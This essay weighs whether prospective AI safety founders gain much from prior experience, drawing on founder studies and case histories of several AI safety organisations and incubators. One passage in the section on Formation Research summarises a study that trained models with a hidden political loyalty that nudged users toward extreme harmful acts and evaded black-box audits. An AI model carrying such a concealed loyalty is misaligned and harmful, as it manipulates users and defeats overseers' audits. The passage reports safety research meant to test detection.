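It is too early to say how the 24 startups will do, and even strong results would be weak evidence about ordinary applicants, because AIM accepted only about one application in 80. AIM asked the founders how likely they would have been to start something within three years without the programme, and the median answer was about 65–75%. AIM concluded that it was mostly helping people take a step they were already inclined to take, but sooner and with less risk.

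### Statistical studies of founders

Success stories are a poor guide to whether experience helps. Fredrik Andersson, who studies nonprofits, wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly that researchers looking only at gamblers who always win would conclude that gambling is always profitable. AIM's examples of GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation have the same problem.

Studies of large numbers of companies can include the ones that failed. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined US administrative records on firms, their workers and their owners. It focused mainly on the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies, whose founders were 45 on average when they started. The results were similar in high-technology sectors, in entrepreneurial hubs and among founders who sold their companies or took them public. Founders who had already worked in their company's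 specific industry succeeded at much higher rates.

The average age doesn't by itself show that being older helps, because it also depends on how old founders usually are. The finding on industry experience is more useful because it compares success rates. It fits poorly with AIM's impression that domain experience matters little, although AIM's founders, unlike most company founders, get their ideas and advice from AIM's staff.

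*Pre-entry experience and the heterogeneity in startup performance* (Bahoo-Torodi, Fontana and Malerba, 2026) is a newer study of companies in a young and uncertain field. It groups 1,255 AI startups founded in the United States between 1980 and 2014 by where their founders had last worked, and follows them to the end of 2020.

| Founders' previous workplace | Startups | Failed | Bought or went public |
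|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 107 | 5% | 14% |
| Universities | 290 | 8% | 20% |
| Suppliers, such as chip and software firms | 311 | 6% | 22% |
| Industries that use AI | 386 | 9% | 16% |
| Unrelated work or no job | 161 | 15% | 4% |

Founders with no related experience did worst by a clear margin, even after the researchers adjusted for team size, funding, area of AI and year of founding. Former academics did well, unlike the former academics in AIM's programme, probably because a university researcher could bring an AI company the technical knowledge it was built on.

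Founders who came from AI companies did no better overall than those from neighbouring fields. Founders who had spent longer with their last employer did not have clearly better results either, although this finding does not cover their earlier jobs. If AI safety is similar, a machine-learning engineer or a government official may already have much of the useful experience, and further years may add less than the first few did. The study also found no clear advantage for people who had founded companies before.

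Other research suggests that experience makes a smaller difference. *Entrepreneurial experience and venture success* (Grežo and Hanák, 2024) combined 80 studies and found a correlation of 0.086 between founders' or managers' experience and their companies' performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.125 for founding experience and 0.105 for industry experience, too close to say which matters more.

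Suppose half of all founders have industry experience and 20% of all ventures succeed. A correlation of 0.105 then means that about 24% of the experienced founders succeed and 16% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. The break-even ratio for a three-year wait was 1.43 with ten useful years left and 2.5 with five. So if three years in the field produced the whole difference, waiting would be slightly better than founding now in the ten-year case and clearly worse in the five-year case.

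The comparison is rough, partly because experience may matter more for outstanding success than for ordinary success. Grežo and Hanák found no significant link between experience and growth across companies in general, while Azoulay and colleagues found a strong one when they looked at the very fastest-growing companies. At AIM, a fifth of the founders produce most of the impact, which suggests that outstanding successes matter a great deal for charities too.

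It is also unclear how much of the difference experience itself causes. In *Re-Examining the Industry Experience–Venture Survival Relationship*, Guenther and Shaver (2023) used Danish records that link employees to employers. They confirmed that new companies survive longer when they employ people with experience in the industry, but doubted that industry knowledge was the reason. People's total work experience and wages explained the pattern better. High wages may partly reflect ability, so comparing people of different ability may overstate how much an able person would gain from three more years of experience.

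A would-be founder needs to know how extra years of work experience would change their own prospects. *Entrepreneur Experience and Success* (Gupta, Qian and Sun, 2025) comes closer to answering this by studying immigrants who were founding their first company in the United States. The wait for a green card (permanent residence) has changed over time for people from the same country, which gave some founders more work experience than others for reasons unrelated to their talent. Those with more experience raised more money, obtained more patents and hired faster. The paper attributes this to larger starting teams, because experienced founders could recruit more former colleagues. It values each extra year at $200,000. But a long wait may also have put off less determined founders, which would make experience look more useful than it is.

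### From companies to nonprofits

Most of this evidence comes from businesses, but Andersson's *How Valuable is Experience?* (2020) studied 118 people who were trying to start nonprofits. Those who had started an organisation before were significantly more likely to succeed in starting one, but education and experience of managing a nonprofit made no significant difference. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Getting an organisation started also doesn't mean it will do much good.

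Some advantages of experience probably carry over from companies to AI safety nonprofits. Former colleagues may be even more valuable there, since employers in the field rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. Knowing an industry's customers and suppliers is less relevant to an organisation without them.

The harder problem is that these studies measure success by whether a company survives, grows or finds a buyer, which shows that customers or investors have valued what it does. As Habryka pointed out, AI safety nonprofits face no such test. Experience might therefore matter more for them than for businesses, because no customers will reject a badly chosen project. It might also matter less, because people may learn little from years of work without clear results.

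## What AI safety founders report

Studies of companies provide little evidence about how much experience helps an AI safety nonprofit, but some founders in the field have described their struggles. These founders range from a student finishing a master's degree to someone who had already built a company. Some of their organisations have since closed.

### A newcomer with expert help

Alfie Lamerton was finishing a master's degree in artificial intelligence in 2024 when he took one of BlueDot's courses. At the end of the course, he ticked a box to say he wanted to start an organisation. He had tried to start one once before and had some other entrepreneurial experience, but he was new to AI safety. Adam Jones, who led the course, invited him to develop an idea together. BlueDot gave Lamerton a small grant and worked with him for eight weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared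 office, and he went on to found Formation Research.

He needed about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress. He worked remotely for part of that time and thinks this slowed him down, because at LISA he constantly had to explain his plans to people and think them through. Legal and administrative work took only about 5% of his time, since BlueDot had introduced him to a firm that handled most of it. He asked a few people he trusted to act as unofficial trustees, and some of them later joined his real board.

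Choosing what to research was harder. Lamerton had set out to work on "lock-in", the risk that AI makes some state of affairs, such as a dictatorship, almost impossible to undo. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, he recalled that Forethought, a research organisation that started at about the same time, was doing the thinking he was trying to do, "but much better and faster than me". Forethought warned in one paper that someone could seize power using AI models secretly loyal to them. Lamerton proposed a six-week project to build such a model and see whether anyone could detect it. Forethought then put him in touch with Fabien Roger, a more experienced AI safety researcher, and Lamerton wrote that the project wouldn't have been as good without Roger's help.

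In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model to push users towards extreme and harmful acts in favour of a particular politician. The models did this only in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. Audits that examined only what the models wrote did not detect the loyalty. MATS now lists Lamerton as a mentor (*Alfie Lamerton*), though in 2026 he was still recruiting a founding team.

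This is a good result for someone with so little background. But the topic came from people who knew the field better, and Roger did part of what Nanda would want an experienced co-founder to do. Lamerton advises talking to specialists early, because working everything out alone would have taken him many weeks longer.

### Engineers from a research training programme

Jai Dhyani and Ronak Mehta took part in MATS in 2024 and then joined the first programme of Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations. Dhyani had more than ten years' experience in machine learning, and in *Jai Dhyani* he lists Meta, Amazon and several startups among his employers. During MATS he worked with METR, which measures what AI models can do, on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench.

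Dhyani founded Luthien to build software for AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. He said he had "no idea how to build a company or a non-profit" when he began, but Luthien raised nearly $190,000 within two months. In early 2026 it changed from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Luthien (2026) explained that grants came too slowly for a fast-moving market, and that a startup programme it had joined accepted only for-profit companies.

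By the summer Dhyani had moved on to a new organisation, Separatrix, which studies whether people can get AI systems to cooperate by dealing honestly with them. In its *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, he called Luthien his previous project and referred to a post-mortem. Separatrix began with about $30,000 left over from Luthien and received roughly $205,000 in donations over the next couple of months. Dhyani wrote that his experience at Luthien had motivated much of the new research. So founding Luthien taught him something he could use in a second attempt, and donors were willing to fund it. He also had far more technical experience to fall back on than most first-time founders.

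Mehta had been a postdoctoral researcher in computer science and left a job as a machine-learning engineer to found Coordinal Research. His co-founder, Jacques Thibodeau, had started an organisation before and done independent AI safety research. They wanted to build a platform where a researcher could describe an experiment in ordinary language and get back the results with a written report. An investor gave them $125,000 in 2025.

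The two men split up that October, and Mehta's partnership with a second co-founder lasted from November to January. In February 2026 he showed the platform to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. He had much more success with his research system, raising its average score on RE-Bench from 0.55 to 1.62 in a month, on a scale where 1 matches METR's reference solution. But Coefficient Giving turned down his proposed $1 million budget in April, citing too little research experience, and he began winding Coordinal down.

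Mehta thinks he tried to do three jobs at once, as organiser, research engineer and cloud engineer, often alone and while raising money. He kept his work to himself because it never seemed ready. If he did it again, he would pursue results outsiders could judge, such as the RE-Bench scores, six to ten months earlier. He also found that AI companies kept building the same tools faster than he could. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, overtook one of his early systems.

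These mistakes differ from the ones Nanda warns about. Founders can quickly learn that a product is confusing by showing it to people, and Mehta could have discovered the problem a year earlier without knowing more about AI safety. Founding experience might have helped him, although Thibodeau already had some.

Research experience affected whether Mehta could get money. A funder that can't easily judge a new organisation's plans will look at what its founder has done before, so a few years of published work may make fundraising easier even if they don't improve the founder's judgement. Mehta also thought that small grants can do harm by keeping a founder going without paying for enough of the work. He said that $125,000 couldn't cover two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months after paying for computing and contractors.

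### Student organisers, a repeat founder and a researcher

Ryan Kidd ran the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland for three years while doing a doctorate in physics, and later became co-director of MATS and a co-founder of LISA. Dewi Erwan ran the effective altruism group in Cambridge, where BlueDot's first courses began, before he co-founded BlueDot. Both of the organisations they co-founded are still operating. Running a student group is good practice for field-building because the work is much the same on a smaller scale. An organiser has to attract people, plan a programme and keep volunteers interested, and soon learns whether people come back. Someone can gain this experience at university, without waiting for a job in AI safety.

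Eric Ho had already co-founded RippleMatch, a recruitment software company, when he helped to start the interpretability firm Goodfire in 2024. One of his co-founders at Goodfire, Tom McGrath, had been an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, so the company fits the exception Nanda made for founders who team up with an expert. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in early 2026, which is a commercial success but doesn't show how much safer its work makes AI.

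Marius Hobbhahn was a machine-learning researcher when he founded Apollo Research. He had worried that operations, such as finance, contracts and office management, would hold it back. A few months after Apollo started, he wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that he no longer worried about this. Many good operations people wanted to enter the field, and new groups could get help from a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that hosts a project and manages its money. He thought effective altruist organisations had struggled to hire for operations because they presented it as the work nobody else wanted. He was more cautious about management, which he called hard but learnable, and he acknowledged that he had very little experience of it.

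Apollo has since outgrown its sponsor. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because it expected more demand for its research and model evaluations than a nonprofit could meet. It was also setting up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. More investors wanted to join its first funding round than it could accept. It reserved a board seat for someone independent of the company and its funders, and that director is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Apollo will now learn whether customers want its tools, but customers may prefer tools that prevent everyday errors to tools that prevent a catastrophe.

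### Hiring and management

An operations specialist argued in 2026 that research organisations are usually led by researchers, who end up struggling with administration in their first year when they should be doing research. The specialist had spent 12 years setting up young nonprofits in other sectors but was new to AI safety, and gave no examples from the field.

Founders may start without a board or any rule about who decides what, and notice only when a funder asks or two people fall out. They put off dull legal work such as data protection, although an organisation may need it before it can take money or employ anyone. If there is no routine for sharing out work, everyone has to go through the founder. Founders also hire for the most obvious gap, when the most useful recruit might be someone to take over operations.

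The argument is sensible, though it comes from someone who makes a living from operations and so has an interest in making it. Years of research teach people little about boards or recruitment. Hobbhahn's and Lamerton's accounts suggest that founders can get outside help with much of the administration. Choosing colleagues is harder to hand over, as Mehta's two splits show.

Hiring too fast was probably the worst mistake at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws. It wanted the government to license advanced AI and independent auditors to evaluate it. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, and congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills three times. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found more money, because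 its traditional donors had declined to keep funding it, and it closed that year.

A former staff member later reviewed what had gone wrong. Within CAIP, the team had grown too quickly, had people in unsuitable roles, and was short of some important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation only partly solved this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early.

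The former employee also blamed funders for demanding too much of advocacy groups. Some funders feared that a clumsy group would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or take up time that policymakers might have given to a better group. The former employee accepted that these risks justified some extra caution, but thought funders had gone too far. By a very rough estimate, less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Major funders also employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, which may have made them more comfortable with research.

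After talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. The two explanations also overlap. CAIP didn't really know how much its meetings had achieved, so donors probably judged it partly by how well it was run. Except for the shortage of technical expertise, its internal problems came from building and leading a team, and more years of AI research would have done little to fix them.

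Sneha Revanur had even less experience when she founded Encode, another advocacy group, at 15. When Qureshi (2026) interviewed her six years later, Encode had helped pass two landmark state laws and was prominent enough that OpenAI had subpoenaed it. Revanur started years before most politicians paid much attention to AI, so she had time to learn before the main fights over legislation began. Her case strongly supports starting early, but someone who founds an advocacy group now may not have six years to learn.

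A new team can also start inside an existing organisation. Andrew Draganov was taking part in LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, when Arcadia Impact asked him to help with a funding application. The job grew into leading a new research team there. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how the team reached eight people in about four months.

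They paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and marked the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Draganov thought that this test and references would have been enough to judge research ability, and that interviews mainly showed whether someone would fit in. Arcadia already worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded the team, and Erin Robertson had years of experience running LASR Labs. Draganov therefore didn't need to build a reputation before hiring seven researchers at once.

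### What the incubators found

When Catalyze began raising money for its pilot in 2023, it hoped to spend $635,000 on 20 participants. It wanted at least 30% of the new organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and at least 60% of participants to find a co-founder they were still working with four months after the programme. It also hoped for at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years.

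Catalyze had raised about $130,000 by 2024 and planned a smaller programme, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025. More than 200 people applied, and eleven organisations took part. Some of their founders already had professional experience. The two founders of Wiser Human, which tests safeguards for AI agents, came from digital risk management, and the founder of the hardware security company TamperSec had spent ten years in product development.

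Finding co-founders seems to have been difficult. When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organisations, it named only one founder for at least seven of them. Two of those seven were separate projects to automate safety research, one led by Mehta and the other by Thibodeau, who later joined forces as Coordinal.

Catalyze Impact (2025) told job applicants that September that the pilot had either made participants' organisations possible or sped up their progress by 11 months on average. The figure came from participants' own estimates, and people can only guess how long they would have taken without help. Catalyze didn't report any comparison with similar founders outside the programme, such as applicants it had narrowly rejected. At the end of the programme, 85% of participants rated the in-person part as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. These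 are good signs that participants found the programme useful, but they don't show how well the organisations did afterwards.

In its report on the pilot, Catalyze named Luthien, Coordinal and Wiser Human as promising examples. By summer 2026, Dhyani had left Luthien and Mehta was winding down Coordinal. An 11-month head start is worth much less if the organisation lasts little more than a year. An incubator can help founders start, but it can't guarantee later funding. At the time of the report, Wiser Human had asked for $400,000 and received $15,000 from Catalyze's network of donors.

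BlueDot Impact also had trouble bringing co-founders together. In the autumn of 2025 it invited seven people to its office for five days, initially for an intensive course. On the first day the staff decided to run something closer to an incubator and aimed to produce at least one pair of co-founders. BlueDot wrote afterwards that it was still working out whether it had met that goal, but also that it had been clear from day one that none of the seven would start something together.

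The participants produced six documents on problems and possible solutions, covering subjects from data centre security to simulated crises. BlueDot concluded that it should screen people more carefully and try to attract pairs who already knew each other. It also planned to stop mixing policy, research and business founders, because the mix had made it hard to go into detail. The staff had spent much longer on Lamerton, who got eight weeks of individual help and access to specialists.

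### Whose stories are missing

Founders whose organisations survive have more reason to write about them, and incubators need good results to attract applicants and donors. Mehta and CAIP's former employee were unusually frank about failure, but both their organisations had raised money. People who gave up after a few months of unsuccessful applications rarely publish an account. Founders who fail also have an incentive to blame funders for their own problems.

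No one can say what these founders would have achieved by waiting. Lamerton might have learned faster as an employee at Forethought, if it had been willing to hire him. Mehta might have avoided some of his mistakes by working at another startup first, but by then AI companies might already have built everything he had in mind. A year and a half as a founder wasn't enough to get him hired at METR, where he applied near the end of his time at Coordinal and didn't get through the work trial.
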